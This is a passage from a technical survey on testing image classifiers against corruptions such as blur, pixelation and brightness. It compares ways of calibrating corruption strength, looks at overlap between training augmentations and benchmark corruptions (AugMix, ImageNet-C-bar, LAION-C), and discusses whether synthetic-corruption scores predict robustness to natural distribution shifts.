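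The difference in sensitivity then appears in the settings. A blur radius of 1.1 is 3.4% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture, and a radius of 3.5 is 1.6% of the width of an ImageNet crop. Relative to width, the ImageNet baseline tolerates about half as much blur. The tester should publish these settings as a separate result and use the calibrated pictures to compare other models with the baseline.

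A poor choice of baseline also distorts that comparison. VGG-19 is unusually bad at recognizing pixelated pictures, so a suite calibrated on it would contain only mild pixelation, which nearly every other model would handle well. Two datasets with different classes also need two trained baselines. If one is badly trained and loses accuracy at low corruption strengths, its dataset gets a milder test. Calibrating on the average accuracy of several different networks reduces both problems. Some accuracy targets probably can't be reached, such as halving a digit classifier's accuracy by brightening alone.

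Cui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did a similar calibration for AugLy's operations in *LookupForensics*, where they built a dataset for tracing a forged picture back to its originals. They wanted 40,000 further altered versions of their forgeries, with the difficulty evenly spread. They took brightness, blur, pixelization, cropping, noise, weather effects and other edits from AugLy and imgaug. They used a pretrained detection model to examine how much each edit changed the images, then sorted the edits into easy, medium, hard and nightmare levels.

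Cui and colleagues sort edits into levels such as medium and hard, which puts very different edits on a common scale. AugLy's settings can't do this. But their description of the sorting doesn't give the cutoffs between levels, so another team couldn't repeat it on new pictures. They also apply several randomly chosen edits from the same level to each picture. Two medium edits together may be as damaging as one hard edit, so a picture's level doesn't fully determine how hard it is to classify.

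### By human recognition

People's answers can set a limit on strength that doesn't depend on any classifier. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that a change which doesn't affect people's answers shouldn't affect the model's either. They object to fixed settings because the same brightening can hide an object in a bright picture and reveal one in a dark picture. They also argue that mean squared error doesn't adequately measure the change people see.

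They use a measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates from the statistics of natural images how much of the original's visual information the altered picture still contains. The visual change is:

Δ = 1 − VIF

Δ is set to 0 if the alteration improves the picture, in which case VIF can exceed 1, or if a second measure indicates that people can't see the change. A Δ near 1 means that almost all the visual information is gone.

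About 2,000 people took part in their experiment on recognizing cars under eight alterations, among them brightness, defocus blur and frost. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues estimated the largest visual change that left people's performance unaffected. For artificial frost the limit was 0.84 for giving correct answers. It was 0.91 for giving the same answers as on the original pictures, whether right or wrong. They turned such limits into a pass-or-fail requirement for a model:

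accuracy on pictures with Δ ≤ limit ≥ accuracy on the originals

A tester can use the same idea to match blur strengths across datasets, by finding the strongest blur at which people can still recognize the images in each one. Any loss of accuracy below that strength means the model missed something people could still see. The limits found for cars don't necessarily apply to digits or birds, so each task needs its own experiment. People also have to be able to do the task. Most people can't name the more than 100 dog breeds in ImageNet even in perfect photographs, so the limit they set for its full list of classes would be misleading.

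Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, got around this by using 16 broad categories. They collected about 70,000 answers from 7,718 people, who saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second. The experiment covered 14 corruptions, including brightness and several blurs, across the whole range of visual change from 0 to 1. People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly once the change passed a turning point.

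The VIF scale can replace an experiment with people only for some groups of similar corruptions. People's curves for five kinds of blur were so close that the differences weren't statistically significant, and the same was true of four kinds of noise. A tester could therefore match a Gaussian blur to a defocus blur by visual change alone and expect people to find them about equally hard. The curves turned at different points between the blur and noise groups, and for the remaining corruptions. Although VIF is meant to reflect human vision, equal visual change on its scale doesn't make a blur and a noise equally hard for people.

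Models can also react differently to corruptions that are equally hard for people. Most networks that Shen and colleagues tested came closer to human performance on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise. If people do equally well on both, a difference between a model's two scores is evidence about the model, not a sign that the matching failed.

Their results also qualify the 2021 finding by Geirhos and colleagues that the best models beat people on most altered image sets. Over the full range of visual change, none of the models tested by Shen and colleagues matched people's accuracy, and the gap was largest for blur. With Gaussian noise, however, three models beat people when the visual change was above 0.85, so a comparison based only on very noisy pictures would have favored those models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the size of the gap applies only to models of that period.

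According to Hu and colleagues, VIF applies to changes that can be described locally as weakened detail plus added noise. Blur and brightness fit that description, and light pixel shuffling may come close because it resembles noise. Patch shuffling doesn't fit because it moves whole pieces of the picture, so a tester would have to measure people's accuracy directly at each tile size, as Burgert and colleagues did.

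### By distance in feature space

Another approach compares a whole collection of clean pictures with a collection of altered ones. A feature extractor, usually a neural network, turns each picture into a list of numbers, so each collection becomes a set of points. The tester adjusts the strength of the alteration until the distance between the clean and altered sets is the same for both datasets.

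The Wasserstein distance is a common choice. It measures the least average movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three clean pictures and 2, 3 and 7 on three altered ones. The cheapest pairing moves the points by 1, 1 and 4, so the distance is 2. In general, for clouds P and Q:

W(P, Q) = min over all pairings of the average of ‖x − y‖

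The method doesn't need to match each clean image with its own altered copy, so the two sets can contain different photographs. It can therefore be used for natural shifts, where PSNR can't be calculated because no clean copy exists.

The measured distance depends on which features the tester includes. If the only features are the average and spread of the pixel values, a full pixel shuffle has a distance of zero. Similarly, *DC4L* (Lin, Jang and colleagues, 2023) states that projecting points onto fewer dimensions can only shrink the Wasserstein distance or leave it unchanged. It uses such a projection because estimating the distance in many dimensions takes a great many pictures. A tester has to use the same features for both datasets, or one shift could look smaller only because its measurement left more out.

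Lin and colleagues use the distance to choose corrections, such as adjusting the contrast, that bring corrupted pictures closer to the clean ones. They prove that a classifier's extra error is at most a constant times a different distance, total variation, which is largest when a program can always tell corrupted pictures from clean ones. The actual extra error can be much smaller. For example, if the altered pictures differed from the clean ones only by a single pixel of a telltale color in one corner, a program could separate the two sets perfectly, but most classifiers would hardly be affected.

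Their method therefore checks whether accuracy falls as the distance grows for a given set of pictures. The corrections still sometimes lower accuracy, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the check wrongly approving the pictures. On impulse noise in CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-10-C with 100 classes, the corrections lowered one network's accuracy from 79.7% to 76.1%.

The choice of feature extractor can also change how much larger a shift seems on one dataset than on another. In *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence*, Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues (2023) blacked out random pixels and measured how often a statistical test detected the change in a batch of ten pictures. When the test used the network's final class probabilities, it detected the change in 19.7% of cases on MNIST and 4.8% on CIFAR-10. When it used a summary of the strongest connections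 inside the network, the rates were 17.0% and 16.3%.

Similarity between a good image model's features can track accuracy much better than pixel differences do. Zhang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of each clean picture and its altered copy, where 1 means the same direction. On ImageNet, nine conditions have a similarity between 0.80 and 0.82. Their PSNR ranges from 11.8 to 26.0 dB, but the model's accuracy on them stays between 37% and 53%. CLIP similarity is therefore clearly better than PSNR for matching different operations on one dataset.

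Part of the agreement is built in, because the classifier makes its predictions from these same embeddings. Using them to set the strengths therefore has much of the same circularity as using a baseline model. The agreement also doesn't carry over to another dataset. In the same similarity range, the model keeps 53% to 76% of its above-chance accuracy on ImageNet, but only 15% to 40% on CIFAR-10.

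### Reporting the whole curve

A tester can avoid choosing one strength by applying many and plotting accuracy against them. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues did this in *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) for networks that detect cancer in tissue images, applying 15 transformations, each at a series of increasing strengths. The plot can show whether a network fails gradually or suddenly, and at what strength.

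Curves can also show that neither of two datasets is simply the more fragile. The structured dropout results from Zhang and colleagues are a good example, because the shifts on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are within 0.5 dB of each other at every level:

| Level | PSNR, ImageNet | PSNR, CIFAR-10 | Above-chance accuracy kept, ImageNet | Above-chance accuracy kept, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 dB | 23.9 dB | 90% | 97% |
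| 2 | 21.3 dB | 20.8 dB | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 18.3 dB | 17.8 dB | 79% | 74% |
| 4 | 15.3 dB | 14.8 dB | 66% | 52% |
| 5 | 12.2 dB | 11.8 dB | 54% | 15% |

The curves cross between levels 2 and 3, so the model looks slightly more fragile on ImageNet when the datasets are matched at 21 dB and far more fragile on CIFAR-10 when they are matched at 12 dB.

Shen and colleagues reduce such a curve to one number without selecting a strength. They give each picture a random setting, calculate the resulting visual change v, and group pictures with the same v. A smooth curve s(v) that can only fall is then fitted to the accuracy of the groups. The score is the area under the curve:

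score = ∫ s(v) dv, from v = 0 to v = 1

This is the model's average accuracy when every amount of visual change counts equally. Computing it takes 50,000 altered pictures per corruption, compared with 250,000 for the five levels of ImageNet-C.

Five fixed levels also leave gaps. Shen and colleagues divided the range of visual change into about 40 equal slices and counted a slice as covered if it contained at least 20 pictures. ImageNet-C covers 59% of the range for brightness, 56% for Gaussian blur and only 33% for motion blur and glass blur. For Gaussian noise it has almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5, which affects how models rank. One network beats a related one on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures but scores lower over the full range. Random settings can leave gaps too. The new test set for shot noise covers 59% of the range, because the amount of noise grows exponentially with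 the setting and few pictures are only slightly noisy.

The area still depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Suppose model A scores 80%, 50% and 20% at blur radii of 1, 2 and 4 pixels, and model B scores 66%, 50% and 30%. On a linear axis, the step from 2 to 4 is twice as wide as the step from 1 to 2, so A's curve averages 45% and B's averages 46%. On a logarithmic axis, the steps are equally wide, so A averages 50% and B averages 49%. Publishing the accuracy at every strength lets readers use either axis.

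Plotting a curve for each dataset also doesn't make the datasets comparable by itself. If the horizontal axis shows the blur radius in pixels, the MNIST curve will fall first because the pictures are small. The tester has to choose a common axis, such as radius as a share of object size, PSNR or visual change, and each has the weaknesses of the measure it uses. But the tester can plot the same results against several axes. If one dataset loses more accuracy on all of them, the conclusion that it is more sensitive to blur is much safer than one based on a single matched strength.

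| Method | What it holds equal | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| By eye | Rough readability | Is the label still correct, and is the change visible at all? |
| PSNR or SSIM | Pixel error or local pattern | How does one operation compare across two datasets? |
| Baseline model's accuracy | Damage to one chosen model | Which other models do better than the baseline when it is equally impaired? |
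| Human recognition | Difficulty for people | Does the model fail on pictures that people can still recognize? |
| Distance in feature space | Change in the chosen features | How large is a shift when no clean copy of each picture exists? |
| Whole curve | Nothing, until the tester chooses a common axis | At what strength does a model fail, and does the ranking depend on strength? |

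## Does training on similar transformations make the test too easy?

A corruption benchmark measures generalization only if the corruption is new to the model. If a developer trained the model on blurred pictures, its accuracy on blur shows how well it handles a familiar condition but is weak evidence of how it would handle other changes. This problem also applies to AugLy's own test, in which Papakipos and Bitton attributed the differences between models to what each was trained on.

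A developer can easily follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions by comparing two lists of names. But functions with different names can produce very similar pictures, and training images collected from the web probably include most common corruptions anyway.

### AugMix

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, followed the rule with care. They took a set of simple operations, such as rotating and shifting, from an earlier augmentation method called AutoAugment. They removed contrast, color, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which covers part of the picture), and they used no noise or blur. AugMix then processes each training picture in five steps:

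1. Make three altered copies, each by applying one to three randomly chosen operations in a row.
2. Average the three copies pixel by pixel, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. Average the result with the original picture, again using a random weight.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to get a second mixed picture.
5. Train the network to classify the original correctly and to give all three pictures similar class probabilities.

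If x is the original, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the altered copies, and w₁, w₂, w₃ and m are the random weights, the mixed picture is:

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

Step 5 adds a penalty to the usual training loss. Let p, p₁ and p₂ be the network's class probabilities for the original and the two mixed pictures, and let M be their average. The penalty is proportional to

JS = ⅓ · [ KL(p ‖ M) + KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) ]

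KL measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, so the penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

The gains were large for the time. Averaged over four networks, the error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50's mCE fell from 80.6% to 68.4%, and its error on clean pictures also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. Most of the improvement came from the variety of the training pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, one network's error was 26.9% with standard training, 17.0% with a single random chain of operations, 13.1% with mixing, and 11.2% with both mixing and the penalty.

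On ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the corruption error by 18 points for motion blur, compared with 8 for pixelation and 7 for brightness. Hendrycks and colleagues had left all blur out of training, so the improvement on motion blur looks like generalization.

### Similar pictures under different names

For *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one type of simple transformation. They overlaid randomly altered copies of each picture, as AugMix does, then tested the networks on motion blur, which none of the training schemes included. Geometric transformations, such as shifts, greatly improved accuracy over training on clean pictures, but color transformations didn't help.

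Overlaying shifted copies can produce a blur. Suppose a picture shows a vertical line one pixel wide, with a value of 240, on a black background. If AugMix averages the original with copies shifted right by 1, 2 and 3 pixels, all with equal weight, the line becomes four columns, each with a value of 60. A uniform horizontal motion blur four pixels long gives the same picture.

To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues describe each transformation by its average effect on a network's internal features. They use the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. If f̂(x) is the list of feature values for picture x, the description of a transformation t is:

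f(t) = average over pictures of [ f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x) ]

Two transformations are similar if their descriptions are close together. An augmentation method, however, produces thousands of different transformations, and their average is a poor guide. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A few relevant examples were enough. They therefore use only the closest training transformation, and call the result the minimal sample distance:

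distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖

The average is over samples of one corruption c. Suppose that, on a single feature, three augmentations have the values 0, 2 and 9 and the corruption has an average of 10. The minimal sample distance is 1, because the nearest augmentation is 9, even though the average augmentation is more than 6 away from the corruption's average.

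Mintun and colleagues trained a network with each of the 512 subsets of nine basic operations, then compared each subset's distance to a corruption with the network's error on that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. It was 0.86 for motion blur and 0.83 for defocus blur, but only 0.35 for pixelation and 0.27 for brightness. They suspect that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for their features to represent it well. The method is therefore good at detecting hidden overlap with blur but unreliable for pixelation and brightness, two of the AugLy operations.

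It also found a less obvious similarity between glass blur and Patch Gaussian, a method from Lopes and colleagues that adds noise to a random square of each training picture. The two are probably similar because glass blur displaces pixels at random. Training on noise may well prepare a model for light pixel shuffling too.

### A test set of dissimilar corruptions

If a method's gains depend on similarity to ImageNet-C, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, each at ten strengths. They chose ten for a test called ImageNet-C-bar and another ten for CIFAR-10.

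Mintun and colleagues matched difficulty first, because a search for the corruptions least similar to those in ImageNet-C would tend to pick the strongest ones. They grouped the strengths of each corruption into sets of five, with roughly the same spread of errors as in ImageNet-C. They then drew 100,000 candidate suites of ten corruptions on which a network with standard training had an average error within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C. For each suite, they measured how far each new corruption was from the nearest one in ImageNet-C. The final test consists of the ten corruptions that contributed most to this distance, including sparkles, concentric waves, a checkerboard of covered squares and a distortion like light passing through water. They chose this procedure before looking at the results for any augmentation method.

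The table shows the error of a ResNet-50 on both tests, and how much each training method improved on standard training.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C, points | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
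| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Stylized-ImageNet repaints training pictures in other styles, ANT adds noise that a second network was trained to make harmful, and DeepAugment alters a picture's representation inside a network. The networks in the last three rows came from other papers and were trained with different settings, so their gains are less exact.

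AugMix and Patch Gaussian are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the dissimilar corruptions AugMix keeps 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. The results are similar on CIFAR-10, where AugMix's gain falls from 15.9 to 11.1 points and Patch Gaussian's falls from 10.0 to 3.3.

Even these reduced gains depend on a few corruptions. Without the checkerboard and blue sample noise corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard training. AugMix still has an advantage, at 54.3%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue sample noise is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, so their distance measure may have failed for that corruption.

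The new test could also be harder for every model except the one used to match it. To check, Mintun and colleagues tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. The models' error rates changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no general increase.

Stylized-ImageNet's result is harder to explain by similarity. Its pictures don't resemble any particular corruption, yet it lost two thirds of its gain. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it mostly helps with corruptions that affect fine detail, which are less common in the new test.

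### Fine detail and broad changes

Their suggestion draws on a 2019 study, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, in which Dong Yin and colleagues sorted corruptions by spatial frequency. High frequencies are rapid changes from pixel to pixel, as in grain or fur, and low frequencies are gradual changes across a picture, as in a bright sky above a dark field. Noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low ones.

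Yin and colleagues argue that a network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely less on fine detail. That helps when the fine detail is damaged, but it leaves the network more dependent on the parts of the picture that fog changes. Their results on CIFAR-10-C show both effects:

| Corruption | Accuracy with standard training | Accuracy after training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% |
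| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% |

On ImageNet, training on noisy images likewise lowered accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 47.4% and raised it on pixelation from 58.3% to 61.7%. A test suite with only noise and pixelation would show the improvement but miss the drop on fog.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained without noise and instead filtered fine detail out of the images before they reached the network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to 91.6% for pixelation and 89.3% for Gaussian blur, but fell to 81.9% for fog and 69.2% for contrast. This is good evidence that the loss of fine detail, and not some other effect of noise, causes the trade-off.

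Training on noise with frequencies similar to a corruption's is not always enough to improve accuracy on that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not broad changes, because most of the content of natural pictures is in the low frequencies.

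*Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) later tested frequency measures on many more models. The measures explained the robustness of some CLIP models much better than clean accuracy did, but no measure consistently explained robustness best across models and types of shift.

Yin and colleagues recommend more varied augmentation. They removed brightness and contrast from AutoAugment, and the remaining transformations raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 86%. Accuracy rose on every corruption except pixelation, where it fell from 73.2% to 70.7%.

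An experiment in their appendix shows how little the exclusion rule can achieve. They trained networks on all the corruptions they could implement except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy was 94.5% for Gaussian blur and 93.7% for pixelation, close to the 95.5% for clean pictures. The networks tested on Gaussian blur had trained on defocus, zoom and glass blur.

### Models trained on web pictures

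Developers of CLIP-style models can't easily keep blurred pictures out of a training set of several hundred million web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, and readily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They argue that a high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect exposure to such corruptions in training more than an ability to generalize.

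They therefore designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five levels:

| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar average color | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the color channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as columns of short line segments | 224 to 60 columns |
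| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on 16-pixel squares from other pictures | 100 to 1,200 squares |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares on a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | Changes of 50 to as much as 255 levels |

Mosaic resembles pixelation, but each block contains a small, misleading picture instead of a plain color. Li and colleagues set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer did no better than chance.

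The evidence that LAION-C's distortions are new to web-trained models is suggestive but incomplete. In the feature space of a CLIP model, LAION-C is further from LAION's pictures than ImageNet-C is (a distance of about 70 compared with 40). Models also classify its images less accurately. But a very strong distortion would be both distant and difficult even if milder versions were common in the training data. At level 5, the stickers cover 92% of the object on average, which would make a picture hard to classify however familiar stickers were.

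The test uses 273 pictures from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. For comparison, Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, rather than the 0.2 seconds used in earlier studies, and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. They gave 11,400 answers in total and could earn a bonus for high accuracy.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA02-L, two large vision transformers, had the highest averages of the 58 vision models tested. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are multimodal chat models from 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

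| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance checkerboard | Geometric shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
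| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |

The best models beat the best people on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model are within 5 points of each other. Each participant apparently saw only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures per distortion. The "best person" row therefore combines different people, and each score has a standard error of almost 3 points.

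Li and colleagues suspect that models do well on stickers by using the visible background. As in earlier comparisons, models and people made mistakes on different pictures. The high scores therefore show that the models can find useful information in a strange picture, but not necessarily that they recognize the object as a person would.

ImageNet-C still has some use for ranking models. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means the two tests put about five out of six pairs of models in the same order.

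Li and colleagues also took a large CLIP-based transformer and trained it further on more than 336,000 pictures from ImageNet's training set, altered with the test distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from about 57% to 88%, with mosaic rising from 45.2% to 80.6% and vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. This shows that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified. It also shows that training on the distortions alone can add 30 points, much more than the gap between the best model and the best people. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

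Some later work is already hard to reconcile with that request. *Back to Source* (2026) uses the six distortions to test models that adapt to the test images as they arrive. This is a legitimate use, but the scores measure how well a model adapts to a distortion rather than how well it performs on first exposure. The mosaics also draw on 5,000 source pictures instead of 50,000, so their colors may match the originals less closely.

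### How much does overlap explain?

Finding blurred pictures in the training data doesn't prove that they caused the high scores. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested a similar claim by retraining CLIP in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* Their test sets contained sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than the ImageNet one was.

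CLIP did better on individual pictures that resembled its training data. It classified about 35% of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate. Yet removing the close matches from LAION lowered overall accuracy only slightly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches can't fully explain CLIP's performance.

This is the strongest evidence against attributing everything to overlap, but it doesn't settle the question for blur. They removed close matches to particular test pictures, and many other sketches may have stayed in the training data. A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), reports that a model trained on many natural photographs needs relatively few artistic pictures to do well on artistic ones. Mintun and colleagues saw the same with impulse noise. A direct test would be to remove all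 visibly blurred pictures from a web collection, retrain the model and measure its accuracy on blur.

### Training for known conditions

Overlap is a problem only if the tester wants to measure generalization. If a factory's camera produces blurred pictures, training on blur is sensible, and leaving it out to avoid overlap with the benchmark would make the product worse. With blur in the training data, the test measures performance under known conditions, which may be what the manufacturer needs to know. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on the distortions lowered the model's score on clean pictures by only 0.6 points.

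However, training on blur may help only with blurs similar to those used in training. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues in which networks trained on several kinds of blur could still fail on other kinds, or on the same kind at other settings. Yin and colleagues' training included similar blurs at the same severity level as the test, which may explain why they still reached 94.5% on Gaussian blur. A developer should therefore train on the whole range of blur the camera is likely to produce, and test on new pictures across that range.

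Preparing a model for many conditions at once needn't reduce accuracy much, as long as training includes examples similar to the test corruptions, even if they are rare. Mintun and colleagues restricted AugMix to different fixed sets of transformations. Using only the transformations most similar to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C improved accuracy by about 1 point over normal AugMix, and using only the least similar ones lowered it by about 5 points.

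Mintun and colleagues propose measuring generalization as well, by dividing transformations into training, validation and test groups, as researchers do with pictures, and keeping similar transformations in the same group. ImageNet-C's extra corruptions are too similar to its main ones to serve as a separate group. If a test suite includes AugLy's blur, a developer would have to remove every kind of blur from training, along with transformations that overlay shifted copies of a picture. This is impossible for a model pretrained on web pictures, so the tester can only report the likely overlap.

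Some recent papers partly address this problem. For example, *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports results on both the original corruptions and Mintun and colleagues' dissimilar ones, and its noise augmentation excludes the types of noise in the test sets.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, trained two versions of a model that inspects photographs of products for missing or wrongly combined parts. They tested both on a mixture of unaltered pictures, pictures darkened by factors of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and pictures shrunk by up to 15%. They trained one version with similar changes in brightness and size, and the other without those changes or related operations such as contrast changes and sharpening. The scores give the probability that the model ranks a faulty product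 as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|
| With overlapping augmentation | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Without overlapping augmentation | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The overlapping augmentation improved both scores by almost the same amount, so it made the model more accurate without making it noticeably more robust. Four other detectors that compare each picture with normal examples lost 9.7 to 34.1 points on the mixed test. Efe and Temizel base their claim of robustness only on the version without overlap, and note that the blur and noise still in its training may have helped. Both versions started from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model whose training data probably already included many dark photographs.

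## Does a good score predict robustness to real changes in images?

Testers blur sharp photographs because it is easier than collecting blurry ones, but they usually want to know how well a classifier will work on unaltered pictures. A distribution shift is natural if it comes from the pictures themselves, such as a different camera, a different country or worse weather, and synthetic if it comes from altering existing images. Scores on synthetic blur predict accuracy on real blurry photographs fairly well, but they do not predict accuracy well on photographs from a new place, or even on a new collection of ordinary photographs.

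### Effective robustness

Models that are more accurate on clean images also tend to be more accurate on shifted ones, so a high score on shifted images may reflect nothing more than general accuracy. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) correct for this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They take a group of standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness, and fit a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its actual accuracy and the line:

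ρ = shifted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

Here β is the line's prediction. The relationship is nearly linear when each accuracy p is converted to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

Suppose the fitted line is logit β(x) = logit(x) − ln 2, which halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, so its predicted odds on the shifted images are 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. The first two models below use accuracies from an example by Taori and colleagues. Model C is a hypothetical version of model A after extra training.

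| Model | Clean accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 |
| B | 90% | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 |
| C | 60% | 42.9% | 55% | +12.1 |

Model B has the best accuracy on the shifted images, but it does worse on them than its clean accuracy would predict. Model C has the highest effective robustness, but the extra training lowered its accuracy on the shifted images by 20 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness. A useful training method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

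### 204 models and 213 tests

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The models include 78 standard ones, 86 that use a method to improve robustness and 30 trained on much more data. The test conditions include natural shifts such as ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in a variety of scenes) and frames from two video collections.

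Among the standard models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00) and on ObjectNet nearly as well (0.95). Most robustness methods left models at or near the accuracy predicted by this trend. The correlation between a model's robustness to synthetic corruptions and its effective robustness was 0.24 for ImageNetV2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet. It was higher for the video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52.

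Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped only a little. EfficientNet-L2, the strongest model in AugLy's test, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, an effective robustness of 1.1 points. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points.

An average over many corruptions can hide differences between them, so Taori and colleagues also calculated the correlations one at a time. These are some of the results for the stored ImageNet-C files:

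| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet video frames | YouTube video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Defocus blur | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Pixelation | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

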